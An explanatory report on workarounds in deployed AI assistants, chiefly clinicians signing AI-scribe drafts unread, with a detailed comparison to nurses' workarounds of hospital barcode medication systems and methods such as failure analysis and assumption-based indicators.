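# Workarounds and the Gap Between Intended and Actual Use of Deployed AI Assistants

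## What a workaround is and what monitoring a model leaves out

An AI assistant is a product that uses a language model to draft, answer or act for a person at work. The company that makes it and the organisation that gives it to staff both have some idea of who will use it, for what purpose, in what setting and in which steps. This is its intended use. Its actual use is what people do with it, including what they do before they open it and after they close it. When people depart from the intended use to get their work done, researchers call this a workaround, a term that researchers studying workplace computing were already using in the 1980s. Someone who monitors only the model's outputs can miss workarounds altogether.

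An AI scribe is software that listens to a medical consultation and drafts the clinical note. The clinician reviews the draft after the appointment, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (2026) reports that scribes are fast becoming one of the most widely adopted uses of generative AI in clinical care. Suppose a scribe produces a draft with no mistakes, but the clinician has another patient waiting, signs the draft unread, and copies one paragraph of it into a referral form in a separate system. The model's output was correct, but the hospital bought a tool whose drafts clinicians are supposed to check, and nobody checked this one. If someone corrects the note next week, the referral form will also keep the old wording.

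The 2026 review *For the record* cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, though those figures may not carry over to today's AI scribes. Yet Medical Economics (2026) reported that the University of California, San Francisco has no technical mechanism to confirm that a physician has read a note before signing it. Robert Wachter, a physician there, doubted that anyone who had seen 49 perfect notes would give the fiftieth full attention.

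### Three definitions

Whether signing without reading counts as a workaround depends on the definition. Kobayashi, Fussell and colleagues (2005) observed and interviewed staff at a large teaching hospital for *Work coordination, workflow, and workarounds in a medical context*, and described workarounds as "informal temporary practices for handling exceptions to normal workflow". Signing without reading fits this definition badly, because a clinician with a full list may do it every day, and a full list is the normal workflow.

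It fits the definition in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008), a study of hospital nurses who, among other things, scanned copies of patients' barcodes stuck to doorjambs. The definition covers staff actions that go against the designers' rules, written or unwritten, or against what the designers assumed or intended. A scribe's designers assume that someone will read what it writes. The definition doesn't require an exception to arise, and the practice can last for years.

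The broadest account is *Theory of Workarounds*, by the information systems scholar Steven Alter (2014). It draws on more than 300 articles and defines a workaround as a goal-driven change that people make to an existing work system to overcome, bypass or soften a perceived obstacle. A work system is people or machines using information and technology to produce something for somebody. The obstacle may be a breakdown, a missing resource, an established practice or a management expectation, and the goal may be the organisation's or the person's own. Alter objects to the word "temporary" in Kobayashi and colleagues' definition, and one of the studies cited supports the objection by describing interns who handed a list of workarounds down to the next generation of interns.

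An investigator can often apply Koppel's definition from outside, by comparing what a person did with what the designers intended. Alter's definition also requires knowing what the person was trying to achieve. If the clinician signed the note unread to save time, that is a workaround, but if they meant to read it and clicked the wrong button, it is a mistake, and the record of the signature looks the same either way. It seems sensible to use Koppel's definition to find possible workarounds and Alter's to understand them.

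Debono, Greenfield and colleagues (2013), in *Nurses’ workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, defined a workaround as behaviour that may differ from the prescribed or intended procedure and that gets round a real or perceived hindrance in order to meet a goal. Only 17 of the 58 studies they reviewed defined the term. Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk (2019), in *Conceptualizing Workarounds*, showed that information systems researchers had not always applied the word to the same phenomena. Rates of workarounds from different studies are therefore hard to compare until someone has compared the definitions. The common core is that people get their work done in a way that designers or managers did not intend.

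### From obstacle to consequence

Alter's theory also explains how workarounds develop, starting well before anyone meets an obstacle. Managers' and designers' intentions, staff members' own goals, and years of unplanned change all shape the structure of the work: its rules, performance targets, rewards, and monitoring. In a clinic, that structure might combine a rule that clinicians review every draft with a schedule that leaves no time for it. *For the record* reports that clinicians in a simulation needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft, which would come to an hour and a half a day at twenty visits.

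A person who cannot meet the target under the rules sees a need for a workaround. They think of possible ones and weigh the benefits, drawbacks and risks of each. Their assessment depends on what they know how to do, how likely the monitoring is to catch them and, sometimes, whether they think the workaround is right. They then choose one, or none. Carrying it out may take seconds, if it means skipping a step, or months, if it means writing software. The workaround then has consequences, some local and others in work systems elsewhere. On this account, having no mechanism to confirm reading, as at UCSF, is one of the conditions of the workaround, because it removes the risk of detection.

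*Making AI Functional with Workarounds* (Lee, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) traces these steps for an AI assistant. A university employee, who was also one of the paper's writers, wanted colleagues without technical training to be able to question the records of a staff development fund through Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot. The transaction log would exceed 35,000 rows a year for a single faculty, more than the model could take in at once. The employee first thought "The AI cannot do this", then had the idea of preparing the data beforehand, and wrote a script that joined and summarised the raw records into short report files for Copilot to read. The script worked, but it also created an unofficial system outside the university's governance, which is a consequence of the broader kind.

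The case rests on one person's account of their own conduct, in a project that had set them against some of their managers. It is therefore weak evidence of how common such workarounds are, but good evidence that important steps can happen outside the assistant. If the script had dropped some rows, Copilot would have given wrong answers while reading its files correctly, and no test of Copilot would have found the fault.

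Workarounds can also lead to further workarounds, as Kobayashi and colleagues found. A clinic that has learnt to distrust pasted paragraphs in referral forms might start telephoning to confirm them, which is a new informal practice with its own drawbacks. Some workarounds become official. In Alter's example, a nurse improvises under pressure, a group of nurses adopts the trick as a better way through an awkward procedure, and the hospital eventually builds it into the official process or the software.

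Alter built the sequence to fit the examples in the literature, so their fit doesn't test it. Alter concedes that many of the original sources gave too little detail to confirm that every step took place, and found no accounts of workarounds that people considered and then dropped. The sequence also assumes that people choose workarounds fairly deliberately, whereas a clinician who has been signing without reading for a year probably no longer makes a choice. It is best used as a list of things to ask about: the rule, the target, the obstacle, the risk of being caught, and who bears the consequences.

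### Errors, sabotage, misuse and new uses

Not every departure from intended use is a workaround, and the differences matter because the remedies differ.

Alter excludes anything that results from inattention, accident or mistake, because no goal drives it. In *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use*, a study of a Dutch hospital, Boonstra, Jonker and colleagues (2021) also excluded one-time errors, as well as stopgaps used during system downtime. Those stopgaps are about the clearest example of what Kobayashi and colleagues meant by a workaround, a temporary practice for handling an exception. Boonstra and colleagues were looking for practices that persisted two years after the hospital had introduced its record system, and they found eleven, including copying and pasting.

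Sabotage is harder to classify. Alter excludes attacks by people who neither take part in the work nor directly manage it. An employee who feeds an AI scribe nonsense so that the hospital will withdraw it is an insider with a goal, and could literally meet Alter's definition. But that employee is trying to stop the work, or this way of doing it, rather than get it done, and better software would not help.

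The sources disagree about whether malicious misuse counts as a workaround. Alter includes ethical, questionable and fraudulent workarounds and does not draw the line between them, though Alter does call it lying when a technician blames a customer for the technician's own error in a repair log. Debono and colleagues excluded intentionally malicious violations and misconduct from the start. Their boundary is more useful for someone investigating an AI assistant. A clinician who signs drafts unread to keep up with a schedule and one who edits drafts to bill for examinations that never happened have both departed from the intended use, but the first case points to a problem with the schedule or the tool, while the second calls for a fraud investigation.

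Some new uses bypass nothing. If a ward team runs its scribe during a staff meeting to get minutes, and no rule forbids it, Alter would not call that a workaround, because the team improvised without an obstacle. The use may well be harmless, but it is still outside the intended use, and whether it stays harmless depends on things like whether anyone at the meeting discussed patients by name.

Intended use depends on the setting. *For the record* describes a comparison in which most of the scribes required the clinician to copy and paste the draft into the health record, so pasting was the intended use. Pasting a draft into a referral form may be a workaround, and nobody can tell the two apart from the keystrokes alone.

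### Work as imagined and work as done

Safety researchers describe the gap between intended and actual use more generally, as the difference between work as imagined and work as done. Work as imagined is the set of assumptions, stated or not, that people hold about how they or others should do a job. Work as done is how someone actually does it, on one occasion or routinely. *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?* (Hollnagel, 2017) traces the distinction to French ergonomics and to a 1955 book by Ombredane and Faverge on the analysis of work.

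Hollnagel's explanation of why the gap persists applies directly to AI assistants. People who plan their own day soon notice when it goes differently, and they adjust the plan or the work. People who plan other people's work, at another time and in another place, do not get that feedback. If a clinician plans to read all the morning's drafts at lunch and does not, the clinician knows it by two o'clock, but the company that designed the scribe on the assumption that clinicians read the drafts may never find out.

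Older schools of management treated the plan as correct and practice as falling short of it. Hollnagel rejects this view. He also rejects rewriting the plan to match whatever people do, because conditions keep changing and practice changes with them. He argues that the difference between plan and practice is better treated as information about the work, which can help keep variation within acceptable limits. *Work-as-Imagined and Work-as-Done*, by Hollnagel and Clay-Williams, similarly defines the two terms without calling either one right or wrong. This is an argument rather than a finding, and it leaves open where the acceptable limits lie, even though leaving a note about a sore throat unread is far less risky than leaving unread a note that changes a dose of blood thinner.

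Hollnagel remarks that organisations feel obliged to find out how people really worked when something has gone wrong, but almost never when it has gone right. This applies especially to faultless drafts, because nobody will look into how a correct note came to be signed.

### What monitoring of the model records

Four parties are involved in producing the signed note. A model developer trains the language model. A product vendor builds the scribe around it, including the recording app, the model's instructions and the note's layout. The deploying organisation, here the hospital, buys the product, connects it to its records and sets the rules for staff. The user is the clinician. One company may be both model developer and vendor, and "developer" can mean either where the difference does not matter.

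Monitoring a model's behaviour means collecting and judging what the model itself outputs or does. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (2026) lists the usual methods for AI scribes. Some researchers compute how far a draft overlaps with a reference text, in words or in meaning. Others ask experts to rate the quality of notes, often on simulated or curated material. Much of the rest consists of surveys and interviews about usability, trust and time saved, which do concern people, but mostly their opinions of the tool. The draft in the opening case would do very well on the text scores and the expert ratings.

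A tool whose drafts go unread could still do well on a measure that takes the user's conduct into account. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, a 2026 pilot study, used a vendor's figure for the percentage of the draft's words that the physician kept. Physicians changed nothing in 143 of 960 notes (14.9%). Some may have read every line and others none, but the score is 100% either way. Average changes per physician ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% of words, which suggests that people used the tool in quite different ways, but the percentage doesn't show how. The vendor's figure was available for only 12.7% of the 7,545 AI-drafted notes.

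Records from the wider system add to what monitoring the model shows. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (2026) reports that clinicians in an emergency department network started 17,780 recording sessions, of which 13,400 ended in a signed AI-generated note. In the other 4,380, about a quarter, the clinician may have abandoned the recording, typed the note by hand, or used a few sentences from the draft elsewhere, but the counts alone don't show which.

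Scoring drafts more thoroughly would not close the gap, because the data doesn't include the missing events. The model receives a recording or text and returns text. A script that trims the input runs before that exchange, and the clinician reads, signs and pastes the output after it. Monitoring inputs and outputs can still expose some departures from intended use, especially new purposes. For example, a vendor that reviews transcripts would notice a staff meeting among the consultations. But the vendor would not see that a clinician had pasted a paragraph into a referral form. To learn that, someone would have to compare the referral forms with the notes or ask the clinician.

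## Writing down the intended use so that departures can be seen

Comparing the referral form with the signed note will reveal the pasted paragraph, but pasting is a departure from the intended use only if the hospital assumed that nobody would do it. Assumptions like this often stay unwritten until an incident makes people argue about them. The investigator's first step is to write them down, preferably before looking at any records, because someone who already knows what staff do may be tempted to describe that as the plan.

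### What suppliers, regulators and employers have already written

The investigator can usually start with the supplier's instructions, usage policy and sales material. The deploying organisation may also have its own policy, risk assessment and training slides.

The European Union's AI Act gives legal weight to the documents of a system's provider (roughly, its developer). The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines "intended purpose" as the use that the provider intends for a system, including "the specific context and conditions of use", as specified in the instructions for use, promotional or sales materials and statements, and technical documentation. It defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use of a system in a way that is "not in accordance with its intended purpose" but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems, including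 other AI systems.

The Act's definition of intended purpose includes sales material. If a supplier tells clinicians in an AI scribe's manual to check every line but promises in the brochure that notes will be ready to sign, it has described two intended purposes. A hospital's policy does not count, so a hospital can forbid a use that the supplier intends. Misuse under the Act does not require a bad motive. If the instructions require review, a tired clinician who signs drafts without reading them is misusing the scribe, and the supplier could hardly call that unforeseeable.

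In England, the stated use also affects which rules apply to a scribe. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a July letter to hospitals from the national health body and the medical device regulator, explains that some scribes intended only to transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review are not medical devices, while those intended to support diagnosis or treatment are. But NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* warns that users who give a scribe free-text instructions may unintentionally get prompts for action, or feedback on a practitioner's performance, that go beyond the product's intended purpose.

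Guidance on AI scribes conflicts over patient consent. Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026) reports that NHS England does not require explicit consent for using a scribe in a patient's own care, but expects transparency. Kuhn (2026), in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, notes that recording laws differ across the United States and that professional guidance there supports meaningful consent. The Doctors Company, an insurer, cites recent class actions as a reason to obtain consent in its *AI Scribe Risk Mitigation Checklist for Practices and Clinicians*. A clinic that puts up a poster about its scribe but doesn't ask patients for consent might therefore be within the intended use in Leeds and outside it in Los Angeles.

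Rules also go out of date. Chueng, in *Overview of developments in AI guidance for primary care*, advises general practices to make sure their scribe has Class I medical device registration. Since the July letter, some scribes have fallen outside device regulation, so a practice that copied the slide into its policy may have a rule its product cannot meet.

Gaps in written guidance are harder to notice than conflicts. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* requires staff to check a scribe's notes before adding them to the record, but leaves open whether a ten-second skim counts. Kuhn objects that a broad instruction to review does not tell clinicians where a note is most likely to be wrong, and recommends comparing the draft with the visit to see whether key information is present, attributed to the right speaker, and consistent with any later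 correction. These checks are specific enough for an investigator to ask whether people do them.

### Failure modes and effects analysis

Engineers use failure modes and effects analysis to work out in advance how each step of a process could fail, why, and with what effect. DeRosier, Stalhandske and colleagues (2002), in *Using Health Care Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, adapted it for the US Department of Veterans Affairs, because on the industrial scale the severity of failures in care consistently came out at the maximum of ten. Their version has five steps:

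1. The hospital picks a narrow, high-risk topic. One hospital planned to review all medication dispensing, realised how large that was, and reviewed oral medicines only. For a scribe, the topic might be the path from finished draft to signed note.
2. It assembles a team, generally of six to ten people from different disciplines.
3. The team draws the process, numbers every step and sub-step, and visits the workplace to check the drawing.
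4. For each sub-step, the team lists the ways it could fail to achieve its purpose, scores them, and looks for causes of those that matter.
5. For each cause, the team chooses an action, an outcome measure and one responsible person, gets managers to agree, and tests the change for new problems.

The score in step four combines severity, from minor to catastrophic, with probability, from remote (once in five to thirty years) to frequent (several times a year). It runs from 1 to 16, and moderate harm that happens frequently scores 8, the threshold for attention. The team drops any failure that scores lower, unless that failure alone could make the whole process fail. For each remaining failure, the team stops and records why if an effective control already exists or if the failure is so obvious that someone would catch it in time.

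One possible failure is that a clinician signs the draft without reading it. A wrong dose could then stay in the record, which is at least moderate harm, and the failure surely happens several times a year, so it scores at least 8. A hospital that can't confirm reading has no effective control, and the failure isn't obvious from the signature. The team therefore goes on to look for causes, such as a full patient list or overlong drafts. The probability scale does little to separate departures, because its top category starts at several times a year and a clinician may use a scribe twenty times a day. Nearly every departure will be rated "frequent", so the team has to rank them by severity.

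The method is better at mapping work than at predicting failures. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, had two teams in one English hospital trust analyse the use of two antibiotics. The teams' maps matched what a researcher saw on the wards. But staff had reported 22 relevant incidents over three years, and the teams had anticipated the type of failure in only 13 of them. Seven of the nine they missed were omitted doses. Failing to read an assistant's draft is also an omission, and a team that asks how each step could go wrong may forget to ask whether people will skip it.

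Shebl and colleagues also object to the arithmetic. The standard method multiplies severity, probability and detectability, each usually scored out of ten, even though a severity of 4 is not twice as bad as a severity of 2. A problem scored 3 for severity, 8 for probability and 8 for detectability gets 192, and so does one scored 8, 3 and 8. Adding a point of severity to each raises the first to 256 but the second only to 216, so the milder problem then ranks as more urgent. The Veterans Affairs score leaves out detectability but combines the same kind of rankings, so the same objection applies. It seems safer to use the scores as a starting point for discussion than as the basis for a final decision. Koppel and colleagues, who drew on one such analysis in their barcode study, combined it with other evidence.

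### Assumption-based indicators

Failure analysis works less well where every part does its job, as when a faultless draft receives a valid signature. In *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson (2015) argues that most major accidents follow a drift towards higher risk, as people relax safeguards under conflicting pressures. She proposes monitoring the assumptions on which the system's safety depends. She defines a leading indicator as a warning sign that one of these assumptions has failed or become dangerously weak, and that someone must act.

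The method starts from a harm, such as a patient getting the wrong treatment because of a wrong note, and turns it into a constraint that nobody acts on a note a clinician has not checked. The team then looks for ways people and software could break the constraint even when every component works. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) applies the same hazard analysis, STPA, to robot-assisted breast screening. The analysis covers whether someone could leave out a necessary action, take an unsafe one, act at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop too early or too late. At the reading step, a clinician might never open the draft, approve one that belongs to another patient, read on Friday what the scribe recorded on Monday, or stop after the first paragraph. The scribe's safety depends on none of these happening.

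Leveson groups assumptions into three types: that the designers' models were right to begin with, that people build, run and maintain the system as the designers expected, and that later changes don't undermine those models. Workarounds are among her examples of such changes. For each indicator, the team records the assumption, how and when someone will check it, and what they will do if it has failed. They choose the response in advance because people tend to explain away unwelcome signs.

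Leveson chooses which assumptions need this treatment by asking whether they could plausibly fail during the system's life, rather than how likely they are to fail. This test suits a new AI assistant because people can foresee that a busy clinician might sign a draft unread, but they can't estimate how often without the data that the monitoring is meant to collect.

Leveson illustrates the approach with the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen in Germany. The designers of the aircraft collision-avoidance system intended pilots to follow it even when a ground controller gave conflicting advice. The wider arrangement depended on the assumptions that two controllers would be on duty and that airlines would train pilots to follow the system. But the Swiss control centre had been working at night without the second controller for a while, and one airline's training had long fallen short, apparently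 with nobody checking it. Each lapse could have served as a warning before the collision.

A broken assumption is easier to find after an accident than before one, and there is little evidence that the method works in advance. Leveson calls her own experience of it anecdotal. She also reports a trial of a related method at a drinking-water plant, which produced 43 warning signs, 37 of them new to the plant. Managers and staff thought 14 were important enough to adopt. This suggests the method finds signs worth watching, but it doesn't show that watching them prevents accidents.

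### An AI scribe from consent to reuse

Jinoos Yazdany, in *AI and the Clinical Note*, describes a patient with serious side effects from tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system. The decision was to stop the drug, but the scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus."

Suppose the same thing happens in an ordinary clinic. The patient agrees to the recording, the scribe captures the visit, and the wrong line appears in the draft. A clinician who checks the draft against their own memory of the visit will probably correct the line before signing, but one who skims may sign the error into the record. If a clinician pastes the plan into a letter to the family doctor before correcting it, the family doctor will still read "continue" after the record is corrected.

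Each step depends on an assumption that someone can write down and check:

| Step | Assumption | Likely departure | Pressure behind it | Sign that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | The patient hears about the recording first and can refuse | The clinician starts recording and mentions it in passing, or not at all | The explanation takes time from a short visit | A clinician records no refusals for months |
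| Recording | The scribe hears the visit itself | The clinician dictates a summary from memory afterwards | Moving between rooms; crashes that lose recordings | The recording has one voice, or starts after the visit ends |
| Draft | The clinician uses the scribe only to write up the visit | The clinician asks it for a diagnosis or next steps | The text box accepts any request | The draft has advice that nobody gave in the visit |
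| Reading | The clinician compares the whole draft with the visit | The clinician skims it or never opens it | A full list; pay that rewards volume | The draft was open for too short a time to read it |
| Correction | The clinician fixes errors in the draft itself | The clinician leaves the error and tells a colleague the right plan | Awkward editing; interruptions | The note says "continue" but the prescribing system shows a stop order |
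| Signing | The clinician signs before anyone acts on the note | The clinician signs a week's notes together | No time between visits | Many signatures within minutes; letters that predate the signature |
| Later reuse | Others rely on the signed version | Staff paste parts of the draft into letters or forms | Systems that don't exchange text | A letter matches the draft but not the signed note |

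Clinicians have described several of these pressures. *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures* (Atiku, Owolanke and Olakotan, 2026) analysed 2,267 passages about AI scribes from four Reddit communities for clinicians. Contributors described consent talks of at least thirty seconds, visits lost to crashes, rough notes dictated afterwards for the scribe to organise, and a pay model that discouraged proofreading. The accounts are unverified and probably over-represent enthusiasts and people with bad experiences. They are good evidence that a departure is plausible, which is all Leveson's test requires, but they don't reliably show how common it is.

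The signs are starting points that each workplace would have to try out, and some need outside evidence to interpret. For example, in a survey of 1,893 patients that Kuhn summarises, 19% expected to respond unfavourably to a scribe, so a clinician with no refusals in six months may not be asking patients whether they agree to one. But only a fifth of the patients approached answered the survey, and patients who dislike the idea may still agree to it.

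The correction row is an example of a full indicator, for the assumption that the signed note matches the clinician's decision. Every month, and again after each update to the scribe, a pharmacist compares the drug instructions in a sample of signed notes with the prescriptions. If a note and a prescription differ, the clinician corrects the note, someone tells everyone who received a copy, and the clinic's manager looks at how much time that session left for reading. This check would catch the tacrolimus error but miss an unread note that happened to be right, so the clinic needs a separate indicator of whether clinicians read the notes.

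An indicator can also track the pressure to depart from the intended use instead of the departures themselves. After the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, NASA set up an independent authority to review engineering decisions. Leveson worried that slow reviews would lead engineers to bypass it, so she suggests tracking how long reviews take. For a clinic, the equivalent might be the number of drafts still waiting when a session ends. A rising number would be a sign of pressure before anyone had skipped a step, and tracking it would not require watching individual clinicians.

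### How many assumptions, and who should write them

A team cannot watch for something it never wrote down, as the omitted doses show, which is a reason to make the list long. But people stop looking at long lists. NASA was collecting 600 measures a month before the Columbia accident, and according to Leveson none helped to predict it.

It is now easy to find more possible failures to watch for. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, a study of radiotherapy planning, language models proposed 190 failure modes. After removing irrelevant ones and duplicates, the researchers kept 79 that earlier analyses had not identified. Software errors accounted for 40 of them and operator errors for 19, so a list made this way may need more attention to what people do, and someone still has to decide what to watch.

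A sensible compromise is to write the long list once and monitor a few items from it. An early version of Leveson's approach listed 250 potential risks in the NASA review structure, but most needed no continual assessment because design or advance planning could handle them. In the same way, a scribe that writes directly into the patient's record removes one reason to copy and paste, and NHS England tells hospitals to insist on such integration. Leveson ranks the remaining indicators by the severity of the harm they guard against. By that measure, a note that changes a drug matters more than a note with clumsy formatting, even if formatting problems are more common.

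DeRosier and colleagues want the team to include someone who knows the work, someone who doesn't and so may question steps that insiders take for granted, and the people who will have to carry out any change. For a scribe, that would mean a clinician who signs notes, someone who relies on them later, such as a pharmacist, and someone who knows what the software records. Staff may not admit in front of the manager who sets their schedule that they sign notes without reading them, so it helps that, under this method, team members also talk to users between meetings.

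Getting these people together is difficult. Shebl and colleagues invited 70 professionals and 14 took part. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* (Färlin‐Helin, Narsakka and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of the method in a Finnish children's department, where teams of three to six spent two to four hours on each process. They found 59 failure modes in eight processes, but staff had proposed 19 topics, and seven were dropped because participants had no time. Only two of the eight teams included a doctor. A small team can still produce a useful list in an afternoon, but if nobody on it signs notes, it will probably have to guess why people sign them without reading them.

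### Assistants with no single purpose

A scribe has one main job, but a general assistant such as Copilot can summarise a contract, write code or plan a party. One could reasonably object that such a tool has no intended use to depart from. Its supplier may specify little beyond a list of forbidden uses.

But people use the assistant for particular tasks, and they can describe the intended use of each. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* gives a hypothetical case in which Microsoft forbids using Copilot to filter job applications, but someone in a company uses it to screen CVs anyway. That would change the system's intended purpose for that company and could make the company the provider of a high-risk system under the AI Act, possibly without its knowledge. The EU has since postponed the duties for such systems, but the example shows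 how one person's choice can give a general tool a specific purpose.

The organisation can write a short statement for each task in each workplace. For a recruitment team, it might read: "Recruiters may use the assistant to draft interview invitations from the approved template. A recruiter reads each invitation before sending it. Nobody enters CVs or asks the assistant to compare candidates." A CV in the assistant's input is then a visible departure from the statement. A team that analyses anonymous CVs for research on hiring could have a different statement for the same software.

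Asking about an unlisted task is more useful than forbidding it, because no organisation can list every task and a ban on everything unlisted would probably push people to hide what they do. After asking, the organisation can add a statement, restrict the task or leave it alone. Each statement also needs a date and a product version, because the assistant can change. NHS England asks hospital boards to review any change in a scribe's functions that might alter its regulatory status. An update that adds suggested treatments to a scribe could make last year's statement wrong even if every clinician works exactly as before.

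## Barcode scanning in hospitals

Hospitals that scan barcodes before giving patients medication define the intended use of their system much more precisely than offices do for a general AI assistant. They write down every step, the equipment checks some steps automatically, and a central database records each dose. Nurses still work around the system, and researchers have been describing how since the early 2000s. These studies are useful for investigating AI assistants because they compare what nurses did with what the database recorded.

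### How the check should work

A nurse giving a drug has to get the patient, drug, dose, route (by mouth or into a vein, say) and time right. A barcode system compares what the nurse scans with an electronic list of what doctors have ordered for that patient. Koppel and colleagues describe seven steps for the nurse:

1. Scan their own ID badge to open the system.
2. Fetch the drugs from the supply area.
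3. Compare the drug labels by eye with the patient's electronic medication list.
4. Scan the barcode on each drug.
5. Scan the barcode on the patient's wristband.
6. Give the drug.
7. Record that they have given it.

If the drug doesn't match an order or is meant for a different patient, the system beeps or displays a warning. The nurse can then correct the mistake, for example by finding the right patient, or override the warning and enter a reason. The nurse can also override the system when a barcode won't scan.

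Suppose two patients share a room and the nurse takes a blood thinner to the wrong bed. Scanning the wristband there would bring up a warning, because that patient has no order for the drug. This works only because the wristband is on the patient's arm, so the nurse must be at that patient's side to scan it. The system can't check steps that involve no barcode, such as whether the nurse compared the labels in step 3 or whether the patient swallowed the tablet in step 6.

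The check does catch mistakes. In one year, at four of the hospitals that Koppel and colleagues studied, 23,828 warnings apparently led staff to change what they were doing, nearly four for every 1,000 times they gave a drug or identified a patient. *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration* (van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues, 2017), the protocol for a Dutch study, cites earlier studies that found errors in 14.4% of doses before hospitals introduced scanning and 9.9% afterwards. *Information technology and medication safety* (van der Veen, 2018) cites a review in which three studies found fewer errors after barcoding but one found more.

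### Fifteen workarounds

Koppel and colleagues studied one hospital in the American Midwest and four on the East Coast between 2003 and 2006. They carried out 62 structured observations, shadowed 31 nurses, and interviewed 29 nurses as well as pharmacists and managers. They sat in on hospital meetings about the barcode system and took part in one hospital's failure analysis, which listed 202 ways that giving medication could go wrong, 92 of them related to scanning. They also analysed a month of override logs from the East Coast hospitals. They included a workaround only if someone had seen, reported or documented it, and they checked hospital policies to confirm that it departed from them.

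"Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems" describes 15 types of workaround, grouped into omitted steps, steps in the wrong order, and unauthorised steps. The last column of this table shows whether override logs were among the sources for each type.

| Group | Workaround | Possible error | In override logs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted steps | 1. Scanning a drug without checking its name and dose by eye | Wrong drug, dose or route | No |
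| | 2. Physicians not reviewing the record of drugs given | Unneeded drugs continue | No |
| | 3. Giving a drug without reading the conditions for giving it | Wrong drug, dose, route or time | No |
| | 4. Skipping a second nurse's check, or the second nurse confirming without looking | Wrong drug, dose or route | No |
| | 5. Giving a dose without checking for new orders | Wrong drug, dose or route | No |
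| | 6. Giving a drug without scanning the patient | Wrong patient | Yes |
| | 7. Giving a drug without scanning the drug | Wrong drug, dose, route or time | Yes |
| Wrong order | 8. Recording a dose before the patient has taken it | Patient never takes a recorded dose | No |
| Unauthorised steps | 9. Scanning a copy of the patient's barcode | Wrong patient | No |
| | 10. Preparing and carrying several patients' drugs together | Wrong patient | No |
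| | 11. Scanning a drug's label after removing it from the drug | Wrong drug, dose or route | No |
| | 12. Scanning one package several times instead of each package once | Wrong drug or dose | No |
| | 13. Leaving the cart, and its warnings, outside the room | Wrong patient | No |
| | 14. Giving part of a dose but recording all of it | Wrong dose given or recorded | Yes |
| | 15. Turning off the sound | Any of the above | No |

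The groups overlap a little. Scanning a copied barcode adds a step but also omits the scan of the wristband, and Koppel and colleagues discuss it under both headings. Staff fixed copies to doorjambs, supply cupboards, clipboards, computer carts and the scanner. Some nurses wore several patients' barcodes on their sleeves.

### What the override logs missed

The override logs contributed evidence for only three of the 15 types of workaround. Observation and the failure analysis each contributed to 13, meetings to ten and interviews to six. Only observation revealed the habit of leaving the cart in the corridor, where the nurse can't see a warning while giving the drug.

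Copied barcodes show why so much was missing from the logs. When a nurse follows the procedure and scans a badge, a drug and a wristband, the database records the nurse, drug, patient and time, with no warning. Scanning a copy of the wristband barcode on the doorjamb produces the same entries, because the copy carries the same patient number. If the nurse then gives the tablets to the other patient in the room, the database will still show that the right patient received the right drug.

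When a nurse overrides the scan because a wristband is torn, the system records the override. Scanning a spare barcode kept on a doorjamb doesn't count as an override. So a hospital that compares override rates will probably think a ward that uses spare barcodes is safer than one that overrides whenever a wristband is damaged. A hospital that measured its AI scribe by the share of drafts clinicians sign would have the same problem. Clinicians who sign everything unread would raise the share, and those who refuse to sign what they haven't had time to read would lower it.

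Koppel and colleagues analysed 307,698 medication administrations (one drug given to one patient once) and found that nurses had overridden the check on the drug in 10.3% of them. The override rate for the check on the patient was 4.2%. These figures don't measure how often nurses used workarounds, because some overrides are legitimate, as when the pharmacy sends two 20 mg tablets and the scanner accepts only one 40 mg tablet, and because most types of workaround don't appear in the logs.

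In 24,620 of the 31,772 overrides of the drug check, nurses reported only that the barcode wouldn't scan, without specifying whether the fault lay in the barcode, the scanner or something else. A manager reading those entries wouldn't know whether to call the pharmacy or the equipment supplier.

Logs might expose more than three of the types, since the researchers examined only overrides from a single month. Ordinary scans might have shown other signs, such as one nurse scanning five patients within a minute. But a single scan of a copied barcode at a plausible time would still look like compliance.

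### Causes

Koppel and colleagues identified 31 probable causes: 11 related to the technology, three to the task, 12 to the organisation, two to the patient and three to the surroundings. Many were everyday problems. Pharmacies sometimes covered a drug's barcode with a label reminding nurses to scan it. Batteries failed, so staff charged them constantly, which made them fail sooner. One hospital group eventually replaced all its batteries. Some computer carts didn't fit into patients' rooms. Insulin was kept in a refrigerator away from the cart, so nurses had to carry the vial to the scanner and back before going to the patient.

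Several causes of workarounds had more to do with judgement than with equipment. Nurses didn't want to wake a sleeping patient to scan a wristband, or to delay an urgent drug. Some relied too much on the scanner to catch mistakes and stopped checking labels by eye. This seems the closest parallel to clinicians who stop reading an AI scribe's drafts.

Each type of workaround had more than one cause. Koppel and colleagues linked giving a drug without scanning it to 19 of the 31 causes. Technology and organisation both contributed to all 15 types of workaround, and the task contributed to 14. A hospital that bought better scanners might therefore see little change if its pharmacy still sent out drugs without readable barcodes. These figures count kinds of cause, so they don't show which cause was most common or most harmful.

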